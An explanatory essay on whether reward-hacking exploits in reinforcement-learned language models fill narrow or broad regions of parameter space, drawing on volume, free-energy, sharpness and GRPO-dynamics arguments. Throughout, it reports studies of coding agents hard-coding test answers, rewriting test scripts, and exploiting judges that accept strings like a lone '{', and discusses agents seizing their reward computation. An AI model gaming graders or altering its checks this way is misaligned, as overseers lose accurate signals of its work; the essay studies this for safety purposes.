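# Whether high-reward exploits occupy narrow or broad regions of parameter space

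## What it means for an exploit to be narrow or broad

Reward hacking happens when a machine-learning system learns to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The behaviour that earns the score is called an exploit. Exploits are common in language models that write code, and researchers disagree about what that implies. Some think exploits fill broad regions of the space of possible networks, so training is likely to run into one wherever it starts. Others think the most extreme exploits are narrow targets that training seldom hits. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about the words "narrow" and "broad", which have at least four different meanings in this debate.

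A neural network is a fixed pattern of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in parameter space and gives the network a policy, which is the probability of each output it could produce. Training moves the network through this space in short steps. At each step, an algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would improve the score fastest, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. The common version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Where training ends depends on the starting point, the score and chance.

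In reinforcement learning, the network makes several attempts at a task (rollouts), a grader scores each one, and the update makes the choices in the better attempts more probable. The grader's score is the proxy reward, which may come from a test suite, a model of human ratings or another language model acting as judge. The true reward is what the designers wanted, and it plays no part in the update. Attempts that the network never makes also play no part, and much of the dispute depends on this fact.

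Take a coding agent whose task is to repair a program until it passes some tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, built a benchmark around this situation from 154 hard programming problems. The agent works in a folder with a problem statement, a solution file, a file of test cases and a script that runs the tests, and it can edit all of them. It can write a correct program. It can hard-code the answers, with a program that recognises the visible test inputs and returns the listed outputs. Or it can alter the grader, by changing the test script so that everything passes. On the visible tests all three can earn full marks. (The benchmark keeps back some test cases that the agent never sees, and hard-coded answers usually fail those.)

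*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same situation a definition that a computer can check. The task is to combine the given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The proxy reward is 1 if the test script returns "True" and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 if the expression follows the rules and reaches the original target. An attempt with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0 is a hack.

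### The worry about extreme solutions

The concern behind this question predates coding agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky hypothesised in *Edge instantiation*, a page last edited in 2016, that for most goals we could write down, the highest-scoring solution lies at an edge of the solution space and looks bizarre to us. For example, if a designer who wants happy people rewards a machine for the number of smiles in the world, the machine scores highest by making microscopic smiles, because more of them fit. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general explanation that an optimiser maximising some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values.

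This is a stronger claim than that instructions are ambiguous. A machine that picked at random among everything that satisfies the wording might well pick something normal, but a search for the top score systematically moves away from normal cases. Capping the score doesn't obviously help. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a machine gets 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Flooding the workshop still has a higher expected score than stopping at four buckets, because the flood raises the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99%. For the coding agent, the analogous extreme is control over whatever computes its reward.

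All of this concerns where the maximum is, not whether gradient training reaches it. Yudkowsky concedes that the problem is much less severe for weaker agents, which search fewer options.

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training generally does not produce an agent that seeks reward for its own sake. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so an agent rewarded for putting away trash gets better at noticing and lifting trash, not at seeking the reward signal. Theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy effectively assume that the agent's learning accounts for every option, but no real agent explores that thoroughly. Turner expects the agent to settle first on something that accompanied reward in the past. A capable agent would then have reason to avoid pressing the reward button, because pressing it would change what the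 agent cares about.

In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner agrees with Yudkowsky that an agent which picks the highest-rated of all possible plans will exploit any flaw in the rating. They disagree about whether trained agents choose that way. Turner thinks that an agent's existing values decide which plans it considers at all, and that it has no reason to look for plans that fool its own judgement.

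I would not stretch this argument to cover all reward hacking.

The essay concerns what an agent comes to care about, and an agent can hard-code a test answer out of habit without caring about reward. The essay also doesn't cover reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which is now the usual case. In that setting, OpenAI compared early and late checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and found that the later ones followed the grader's preferences more closely, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. This shift is still far from seizing control of the grader.

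A second objection is to the idea that exploits must be likely because there are so many of them. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) dispute a claim about scheming, meaning good behaviour in training for the sake of hidden goals, but their reasoning also applies to exploits. They apply the same counting argument to ordinary learning. If a network is trained on 992 addition problems out of 100 million, then of all the functions that fit those 992, the share that gets even half of the rest right is too small to compute with standard tools. By this argument, networks should fail on new sums, but in practice they generalise.

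Belrose and Pope also cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data. These bad networks were usually close in parameter space to the good ones, but ordinary SGD still reached a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

So we can't infer the probability of cheating from the fact that there are many ways to cheat. But the analogy is imperfect, because Goldstein's good and bad networks had nearly the same training score, whereas an exploit often scores higher than honest work. Counting functions also doesn't measure how much parameter space each one takes up, which requires a separate calculation.

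The case for the broad view rests mainly on the higher score that exploits earn. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's rating. Some of the tests are wrong. An agent that cares only about the correct tests earns less than one that also satisfies the wrong ones, so training favours the second. The argument doesn't depend on a particular exploit, because an agent can score higher by following the proxy wherever it differs from the true reward.

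*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that reward hacking is a structural consequence of optimising proxies with capable models, not an artifact of particular training choices. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models in a coding environment began trying to rewrite their tests during reinforcement learning, although no prompt suggested it. They failed at first, went back to solving the problems, and later rewrote the tests successfully. We would expect this pattern if the exploit is easy to find again, at least in an environment where models can edit the tests.

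Mallen and Shlegeris don't think, however, that training always produces the highest-reward behaviour. They think many current models probably finish training without learning hacks that would have been rewarded, because the models never tried them. Turner's view is close to theirs on this point. The two views still differ on how often a training run will find a given exploit, which depends on the exploit.

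### Four readings of "narrow"

An exploit is narrow in the space of outputs if, for a given task, it scores highly but loses its score when the text changes slightly, as when a judge accepts a wrong answer only in one odd format. Researchers can test this by probing the grader, without training a model. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) did so for process reward models, which rate the steps of a solution. It searched for strings of tokens that raise the rating and measured the size of the high-reward region around them. For one model, with strings of 100 tokens, the region had a volume of 1.49, against 0.69 around random strings. The paper calls this quantity "basin volume", but it measures breadth among outputs and is not direct evidence about breadth among weights.

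Sharpness is about weights. It is the rate at which the proxy reward falls as the weights move away from a solution. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a definition. Write J(θ) for the average proxy reward at weights θ. A maximum θ* is flat, for a radius E and a tolerance L, if

J(θ*) − J(θ* + ε) ≤ L for every shift ε of length at most E.

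A sharp maximum breaks this condition even for a small radius or a generous tolerance. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often sits at sharp maxima. Their proof links flatness in the weights to flatness in the outputs. It assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise and a smooth proxy reward, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. They also say they have not ruled out regions that are flat and wrong. Measuring gradients and curvature at a hacking policy, or changing its weights slightly and tracking the reward, would give evidence on this reading.

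Basin volume is the share of parameter space whose points show the exploit. Because parameter space is unbounded, this share has to be defined relative to a probability measure, such as the one produced by adding random noise of a fixed size to the starting model. When a model has many weights, volume and sharpness can be very different measures of breadth. Halving a region's width in each of 1,000 directions shrinks its volume by a factor of 2 to the power 1,000, even if the region stays perfectly flat in a billion others. Studies that sample weights at random or estimate the volume around a solution provide evidence about basin volume.

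An exploit can also be broad in its basin of attraction, the set of starting points and random choices from which training ends in the exploit. Developers would most like to know the size of this basin. They can estimate it by repeating the training with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) and counting how many runs end in the exploit. The result depends on the whole training procedure, including the starting model. Khalifa and colleagues found that the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat when they applied reinforcement learning directly. They then fine-tuned it on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2% contained cheating, and after the same kind of reinforcement learning it cheated on 96% of problems. The tests had not changed, so the exploit was as broad in the space of possible outputs as before.

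A boat race shows that sharpness and attraction are separate properties. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, used a small simulated track on which an agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise. The designers want the agent to complete laps, but it can exploit the reward by stepping on and off a single tile forever. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks, and all ten learned to follow the track. They then moved each network's weights in small steps along directions that barely change the proxy reward, correcting any drift and steering toward behaviour as different as possible from the original. Three of the ten walks ended at the exploit, with no net progress around the track.

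In those three cases, a nearly level path leads from honest behaviour to the exploit, so the exploit is not an isolated peak when judged by sharpness. It looks narrow when judged by where training ended, because none of the ten runs arrived there. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Huang and colleagues trained on the true reward, which gives no credit for stepping on and off a tile. Training on the proxy might well have found the exploit. The rate of three in ten also doesn't measure the exploit's volume, because the walks were designed to find unusual behaviour. A level path shows that a route to the exploit exists, but finding out how often training takes it would require repeated training on the proxy.

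### Mild and extreme exploits

Flattery, padding and hard-coded answers are mild exploits, close to what a language model does anyway. An extreme exploit, such as an agent rewriting its own reward, is far from ordinary behaviour and scores near the proxy's maximum. The difference is one of degree and depends on the setting. Editing a test script in an open folder takes a few lines of code, while breaking into a separate machine that computes the reward takes a long chain of steps, and the reward may not rise until the last one.

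Even the two more similar exploits, hard-coding answers and modifying the test file, can differ in how often they occur under the same pressure. Gabor and colleagues tested three commercial coding agents from 2025 on 145 problems with sound tests. The agents hard-coded answers in 4 of the 435 results and modified the test file in 1, where the submitted program was correct anyway. On nine further problems, the tests rejected some valid answers, so honest work often could not pass. The agents hard-coded answers in 9 of those 27 results and modified the test file in none. These numbers are small and come from finished products, not training runs, but they suggest that pressure can make one exploit common without making another more frequent.

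Mild and extreme exploits need separate answers because the arguments above don't apply equally to both. If the starting model occasionally hard-codes an answer, reinforcement learning can strengthen that behavior. If it never produces the long chain of steps an extreme exploit requires, the reward at the end of the chain has no effect, however large. Finding mild exploits in many runs is therefore good evidence that they are easy to reach, but poor evidence about extreme ones.

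Mild and extreme exploits also differ in how much reward they can add. If the proxy reward is pass or fail, an agent that hard-codes every visible answer already gets full marks, and altering the grader can only make that result more reliable. As in the cauldron example, going from 99.9% to 99.99% is a real gain, but it gives gradient training very little to work with. An open-ended score has no such ceiling, so an extreme exploit may score far higher than a mild one. Yudkowsky's warning about stronger agents also applies mainly to extreme exploits, because new abilities give an agent new options, and training may then find an exploit that no earlier model could have carried out.

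## Volume arguments: when wide regions of parameter space should win

The best theoretical reason to expect training to rarely find extreme exploits is that they may occupy far less volume in parameter space than ordinary behaviour does. If an exploit's region is narrower, the difference in volume is enormous because the space has billions of dimensions. A process that picked weights at random would then almost never land on the exploit, but it is much less clear that training resembles such a process.

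Suppose that honest behaviour and an exploit each fill a box in parameter space. The exploit's box is 0.9 times as wide in each of 1,000 directions and equally wide in all the others. Its relative volume is 0.9 to the power 1,000, or about 10^−46. A difference of only 1% in each of 10,000 directions gives about 10^−44. Exploits can therefore greatly outnumber honest solutions and still take up far less space. If there were 10^40 separate exploits as small as the first one, together they would have about two millionths of the honest region's volume.

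Under this arithmetic, however, the exploit could also occupy the broader region. An agent that edits the test script so that everything passes can use one trick for all problems, while an honest agent needs a different program for each. The trick may put fewer constraints on the weights and therefore fill more of parameter space.

The choice of probability measure matters here because the sets of solutions usually extend to infinity. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* explains that each training example removes only about one dimension from the set of weights that fit the data, and a large network has far more weights than examples. One option is to measure the sets using the distribution of starting weights. Another is to compare their dimensions instead of their volumes, but in early experiments on networks with about 20 weights, dimension was a poor predictor of which solution training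 found.

### Training follows a slope

Because gradient training only goes downhill in loss (or uphill in reward), it may never reach a huge region behind a ridge, even if many runs end in a small region at the bottom of a long slope. Theorists can calculate exactly where training ends up for some very simple networks. In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026), the solution training reaches depends on the starting weights plus a correction that depends on the step size and the whole path.

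Some features of training favour broad regions. The noise from small random batches can push the weights toward flatter minima, according to earlier work reviewed in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026). Plain gradient descent with step size η also cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η.

The volume argument holds exactly for one training method, Langevin dynamics. This method adds random noise to each step, in an amount that makes the weights eventually visit every region in proportion to its posterior probability, which is its volume weighted by how well the weights there fit the data. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derives from this that the probability of landing in a given minimum is proportional to that minimum's total weighted volume.

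Ordinary training is not guaranteed to favor wide regions. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call it "likely false" that real networks sample from the posterior. Langevin dynamics would need unrealistically long runs to do so, and plain gradient descent fails to do so even within a single basin, because it approaches the minimum exponentially faster along steep directions than along shallow ones. They find it reasonable to make the weaker claim that the share of runs ending in each separate low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume.

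### Is gradient descent roughly a random draw?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues give the most direct evidence for the weaker claim. They trained a small network a million times, from random starting weights, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They kept only runs that fitted all 10,000 training images. They identified each trained network by the labels it gave to 100 new images, which can be labelled in about 10^30 ways.

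For comparison, they estimated how often each labelling would appear if someone drew weights at random and kept only the draws that fitted the training images. Sampling this way would take far too long, so they used an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. For the most common labellings, the two probabilities typically agreed within a factor of ten. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods.

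Mingard and colleagues describe the first probability as a measure of the labelling's basin of attraction. The second is a basin volume. They were therefore comparing two of the meanings of "broad", which nearly coincided for common outcomes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports a similar match on a simpler task.

This evidence is weakest for rare outcomes, which are central to the dispute about extreme exploits. A million runs are too few to estimate the frequency of an outcome that occurs once in a billion, and Mingard and colleagues say they can only conjecture what happens to the rare labellings. All the networks they compared also had a perfect training score, so the comparison can't show whether an exploit's higher score draws training toward it from far away in parameter space.

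Other researchers dispute the match between SGD and random sampling. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew random weights for a small image classifier until they had 2,000 networks that fitted 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. These networks classified 82.8% of new images correctly, compared with 96.3% for networks trained with SGD. An earlier study had found no such gap, but it started SGD from unusually large weights, so training stopped almost as soon as the network fitted the data. When Peleg and Hein used those starting weights, SGD's accuracy fell to 83.6%.

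They concluded that the networks that generalised well made up a small part of the space of perfect fits, but that SGD still found them consistently. If training can reliably reach a small region of good solutions, it could also reach a small region of exploits, so low volume may not protect against them.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that random draws can generalize worse than gradient descent in a simplified setting, where networks reconstruct a hidden matrix from a few measurements. As the layers get wider, a random draw that fits the measurements ends up predicting the rest no better than a draw that ignores them, although gradient descent is known to do well on such problems. As the network gets deeper, random draws that fit the measurements approach perfect prediction. Whether volume is a good guide can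 therefore depend on the network's width and depth.

The amount of training data also matters. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) uses networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so measuring volume means counting networks. There are too many to list, so the paper uses a random walk that steers away from kinds of network it has already visited often, which makes it possible to estimate how common even the rare kinds are. With 30 training images of digits, a typical network that fit them perfectly classified 28.5% of new images correctly, compared with 55.9% for SGD. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0% and 81.7%.

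The gap shrank between 30 and 600 images in all six combinations of network and dataset, though it grew slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of them. This overall decline would explain why Peleg and Hein found a large difference with 16 images and Mingard and colleagues found a small one with 10,000. It is unclear which case reinforcement learning resembles. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, less than a label for one of ten digits, so rollouts may constrain the weights less than the same number of labelled images.

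### The volume of a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimated volumes for larger networks. They move a trained network's weights in a random direction and record how far they can go before the outputs change by more than a small threshold. They then calculate the volume of the surrounding region from many such distances. The simple version of this method almost always underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude, because a few very long directions contribute most of the volume and random directions miss them. They correct for this by sampling the flatter directions more often.

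For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability of drawing a network equivalent to the trained one from the starting distribution is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Training still reached that region, so a tiny absolute volume does not prevent training from finding a region. Only comparisons between regions can support a prediction, and even these depend on the starting distribution, because a region far from the distribution's centre gets little probability however wide it is. For an exploit learned in reinforcement learning, a distribution centred on the model before that training would be more relevant.

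Scherlis and Belrose made one comparison that resembles the one between exploits and honest behaviour. They trained one image classifier normally and another to do well on its training images but badly on a separate set. The second classifier generalised worse and ended in a smaller region than the first. Its region was the larger of the two for much of training and became the smaller only after about 30,000 steps, when the classifier began to overfit strongly.

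This gives some support to the idea that contrived behaviour takes up less space. But Scherlis and Belrose caution that they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. Their method also counts only weights that can be reached in a straight line from the trained network without leaving the region, so it would underestimate the volume of an exploit that a network can implement in many unconnected parts of parameter space.

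### Free energy: breadth against score

The statistician Sumio Watanabe derived a formula for how the balance between a region's breadth and its score changes as data accumulate:

F = nL + λ log n

- F is the region's free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the posterior weight it receives. The region with the lower F is preferred.
- n is the number of training examples.
- L is the average loss per example at the best point in the region.
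- λ is the local learning coefficient, which is lower for broader regions.
- log is the natural logarithm.

λ measures how fast the volume of nearby weights with loss within a small amount c of the minimum shrinks as c decreases. The volume is proportional to c^λ, so halving c divides it by 2^λ. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is half the number of directions, and it is smaller if the loss stays flat in some of them.

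Suppose an exploit region has a loss lower by 0.001 and a λ higher by 10 than the intended region. Its lower loss reduces F by 0.001 × n, and its narrowness increases F by 10 × log n. At n = 100,000 the reduction is 100 and the increase is 115, so the posterior favours the intended region. At n = 120,000 the reduction is 120 and the increase is 117, so the posterior favours the exploit. The switch happens near n = 116,700, and it is abrupt because posterior weight depends exponentially on F. With 20% more data, the odds go from more than three million to one against the exploit to about 20 to one in its favour.

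In this model, a broader competing region only delays an exploit that scores better, because n grows faster than log n. If the exploit's loss is lower by 0.1 instead of 0.001, it takes over after about 650 examples. If its λ is also higher by 10,000 instead of 10, it takes over after about 1.4 million. The argument for narrow exploits therefore requires actual values of λ. If an exploit has both the better score and the lower λ, the formula favours it at every sample size.

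Breadth matters most when two regions have equal scores. The region with the lower λ is then favored by a margin that grows with n. A coding agent that already passes every visible test is close to this case, because altering the grader would add almost nothing to its reward.

### What changes in reinforcement learning

Watanabe's formula assumes a fixed source of examples and a loss that measures how improbable they are under the model. Reinforcement learning meets neither assumption, because its data are the agent's own attempts, which change as the agent changes, and each attempt comes with a reward instead of a correct answer.

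Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the free energy formula to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replace the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the policy's own, and reweight old attempts to estimate how well a new policy would do. The free energy becomes nG + λ log n, where G is the regret and n is the number of attempts. Their theorem requires that no attempt can earn more than the best average return from its starting position, which is true, for example, when the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy.

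For reward hacking, we have to measure regret in proxy reward, because that is the only reward used in training. The worked example then applies with a reward gap in place of the loss gap.

Elliott and colleagues tested the qualitative prediction that training should pass from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. A simulated mouse had to find cheese on a grid, and the cheese was often in the top-left corner. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the average estimate of λ rose from 28 to 126 to 329 over the three stages, so the unwanted behaviour of heading for the corner occupied a broader region than going straight to the cheese.

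Elliott and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in reward models, which may learn that longer answers are better because that rule is simpler than a real standard of quality. If so, some mild exploits occupy broad regions of parameter space and also earn high reward.

The paper leaves open how its idealised learner relates to SGD, and for rare exploits the two can differ completely. The idealised learner reweights attempts that other policies made, so a policy whose own attempts never appear in the data gets an estimated regret of zero, the best possible value. The estimate becomes reliable only when the data include enough of those attempts. In gradient training, by contrast, an exploit that no rollout has tried contributes nothing to the update. The starting model also matters more in practice, because its influence on the formula fades as n grows, but a real training run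 may stop long before that happens.

### Why sharpness depends on scale

Sharpness is easier to measure than volume or λ, but in 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out a defect in it. Many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. As Peleg and Hein explain, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the output of such a network by the same number. You can therefore multiply one layer by 10 and divide another by 10 without changing the output for any input.

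Rescaling a network's weights can change the sharpness of its loss without changing the function it computes. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, that should satisfy ab = 1, and its loss is (ab − 1)². At a = b = 1, the largest curvature is 4. At a = 0.1 and b = 10, the network computes the same function, but the largest curvature is about 200. Someone could therefore make either an exploit or an honest policy look 50 times as sharp without changing its behaviour.

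λ doesn't have this problem. Rescaling the layers multiplies the volume within each loss threshold by a constant, and this leaves the exponent alone.

Sharpness can still be useful despite this objection. Peleg and Hein found that the scale of the starting weights greatly affects where SGD ends up, so sharpness at the scale used in training can affect the outcome. Comparing the sharpness of an exploiting model and an honest one is also more reliable when both started from the same model and their layers have kept similar scales. Studies that measure the sharpness of hacking policies need to check that the layer scales are similar.

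### Nearly every proxy is hackable

A theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, often comes up in support of the broad view. The paper calls a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that if the set of available policies contains an open set (some policy together with every small variation of it), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The result still holds when the set is limited to policies that score near the maximum, because that set also contains an open set.

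One of their examples is a cleaning robot. Its owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot must either always or never clean each room, but hackable if it can clean a room some of the time. Cleaning only the attic then earns a higher proxy reward than always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time (1 versus 0.9), even though its true reward is lower (1 versus 1.9).

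The general proof has the same basis. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, there is some direction in which one rises while the other falls. Even an arbitrarily small step in that direction produces a misranked pair of policies, so the loss of true reward can also be arbitrarily small.

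This is an existence proof, so it doesn't show how much volume the exploits occupy. Suppose the robot makes a small random change to its three cleaning probabilities. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward move in opposite directions about 30% of the time. If the proxy values the rooms at 1, 1 and 0.99, they do so about 0.15% of the time, yet both proxies are hackable. These percentages are shares of policy space. The corresponding shares of a network's parameter space may be very different, because equal volumes of policy space can correspond to very unequal volumes of weights.

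A useful unhackable proxy usually exists when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missing from the original proof, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line.

Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path training takes, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They propose that future work weight hackability by how likely training is to encounter the policies in question.

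## How reinforcement learning finds and amplifies an exploit

Training can end in the same exploit almost every time even if that exploit occupies a tiny part of parameter space. This is because reinforcement learning samples outputs from a model and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable, rather than sampling weights at random. How often runs end in an exploit therefore depends on whether the model ever produces it (discovery) and how fast its probability then grows (amplification), and neither is calculated from the exploit's volume in parameter space.

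### Discovery

Write p for the initial exploit probability and N for the number of rollouts in a run. If the rollouts are independent and p stays fixed, the chance that at least one of them shows the exploit is

1 − (1 − p)^N

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on programming problems for 120 steps with eight rollouts per step, or 960 rollouts in total. In a run of that size, an exploit with a 1% chance of appearing in each rollout has a more than 99.9% chance of appearing at least once. If the chance per rollout is 0.01%, that falls to about 9%, and at 0.0001% it falls to about 0.1%. In a run of 100 million rollouts, even the rarest of these exploits would almost certainly appear, about 100 times on average.

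Qwen3-8B readily found shortcuts in Jiang and colleagues' test set, taking one, such as hard-coding, in 5,466 of the 25,352 attempts where it could not edit the tests. If that rate held on every problem, a group of eight rollouts would contain at least one shortcut about 86% of the time.

Small values of p, the probability that the model produces the exploit, are hard to measure. EleutherAI tried in *reward hacking indicators*, reasoning that a model would be very unlikely to become a reward hacker if its exploit rate were low enough relative to the length of the training run. The researchers began the model's reasoning with text that leads toward an exploit, counted how often the exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text unprompted. Early in training, this underestimated the true rate by two to five orders of magnitude, because most early exploits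 came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. Since p sums the probabilities of every text that produces the exploit, it can be much larger than the probability of any one text a researcher thinks to check.

Which exploit a model learns, and how quickly, also depends on the prompt and on earlier training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In the number game of Khalifa and colleagues, two models could each cheat by changing the target number or by overriding the check in the test file. A 3-billion-parameter model trained directly with reinforcement learning learned to change the target to a number it could reach. A 7-billion-parameter model that had first seen some cheating examples learned to override the check.

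The formula's weakest assumption is that p stays fixed, because training on the honest task can raise it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge model a hidden preference, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise. Where hacking occurred, it began between steps 68 and 478. It tended to begin earlier when the favoured feature had often accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps, though this pattern rests on only six runs. Rewarding those good answers probably made the feature more common before the bonus had much effect.

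### Amplification

Sampling an exploit once is rarely enough for training to amplify it. Many laboratories train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts at the same problem. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

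Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, work out the advantage of a passing attempt in a group of eight under pass-or-fail rewards. If a share q of the group passes, it is

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Suppose one of the eight attempts is an exploit and it passes. If all seven honest attempts fail, q is 1/8 and the exploit's advantage is 2.47. If six honest attempts pass and one fails, q is 7/8, and the exploit and the six honest passes each get an advantage of 0.35. If all seven pass, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal. An exploit is therefore reinforced most strongly on problems that the model can't yet solve honestly.

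Lyu and colleagues tested which exploits take over when a model is trained against judge models that mark mathematics answers. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The model in training had 1.5 billion parameters and almost never wrote such things (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they mixed 14 known patterns into its fine-tuning data at different rates. They defined a pattern's exposure as how often the model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where a pattern took over, the first to do so had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six of them.

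The model produced between 234 and 804 rewarded responses with each pattern before that pattern took over. In a control run without the added examples, it produced 5 such responses in 76,800, and no pattern took over. The discovery formula gives the chance of a first hit, but a takeover in this setting needed hundreds of hits. The number needed surely depends on the step size and other settings, because Jiang and colleagues' runs had only 960 rollouts in total and still ended mostly in cheating when nothing penalised it.

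Patterns took over more often on hard problems, as the advantage formula implies. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of experiments, each pair differing only in whether the pool of problems was hard or easy. In seven pairs, a pattern took over only in the hard-problem experiment, and the reverse happened in none. An accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. The two pools also drew on different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

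However, a flawed grader isn't enough to cause hacking. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives equations for GRPO with a noisy grader, and in these equations wrong answers spread only if they pass more often than right ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a matching result in three model families. False passes did not become more common in any of them when the test suites let many wrong programs through but still favoured correct ones on average.

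This is good evidence that not every gap between proxy and true reward grows into an exploit. It is weaker evidence about a particular exploit, because an average over wrong answers can hide one kind that always passes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic grading errors can make training collapse in ways that the overall error rate doesn't predict. Whether an exploit grows depends on how its pass rate compares with that of the other attempts at the same problem.

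As an exploit becomes more common, training can reinforce it more strongly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. In that setting, part of the push toward hacks is proportional to the share of accepted answers that are already hacks. A second part depends on whether learning to give correct answers also makes hacks more likely, and it can be negative and strong enough to reverse the exploit's growth.

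*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO settles at a higher success rate than the reference model's. Success here means a reward of 1, so if the grader is flawed, exploits that earn that reward also count as successes.

A later exploit can replace the first one to take over. In several runs by Lyu and colleagues, the first pattern gave way to one that the judge accepted more often. In another run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had already disappeared from the model's outputs, and the first one stayed. Under pass-or-fail grading, a mild exploit that always passes may protect against an extreme one, because once every attempt in a group passes, nothing rewards further search.

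### A policy with one parameter

A model with a single adjustable number θ shows how all this looks in parameter space. The policy uses the exploit with probability p and works honestly otherwise, where

p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

If the exploit earns Δ more reward than honest work on average, the average reward is a constant plus Δp, and its slope with respect to θ is Δp(1 − p). The slope is about 0.001Δ at p = 0.001, 0.25Δ at p = 0.5 and 0.001Δ again at p = 0.999. The reward landscape is therefore nearly flat before the policy discovers the exploit, steep during the switch and nearly flat afterwards.

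Δ, the exploit's advantage in pass rate over honest attempts, shrinks as the model gets better at the task. If the exploit always passes, Δ is 0.8 when honest attempts pass 20% of the time and 0.05 when they pass 95% of the time. A model that learns the task before it finds the exploit will therefore switch to the exploit much more slowly.

Plain gradient ascent takes most of its steps on the first flat stretch. With Δ = 1 and a step size of 1, p takes about 905 steps to climb from 0.1% to 1%, about 95 more to reach 10%, and about 27 more to reach 90%. A monitor of average reward would show almost no change for 900 steps and then a jump. Legitimate skills can emerge the same way. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found long plateaus followed by abrupt success in two model families, and *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard problems that stay unsolved for many steps because every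 attempt in the group fails.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation shortens the plateau. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, which average over sampling noise, the push on θ is about 16 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.001, compared with 250 times without the division. With groups of eight samples, though, the ratio is still about 175, because most groups contain no exploit when p is 0.001.

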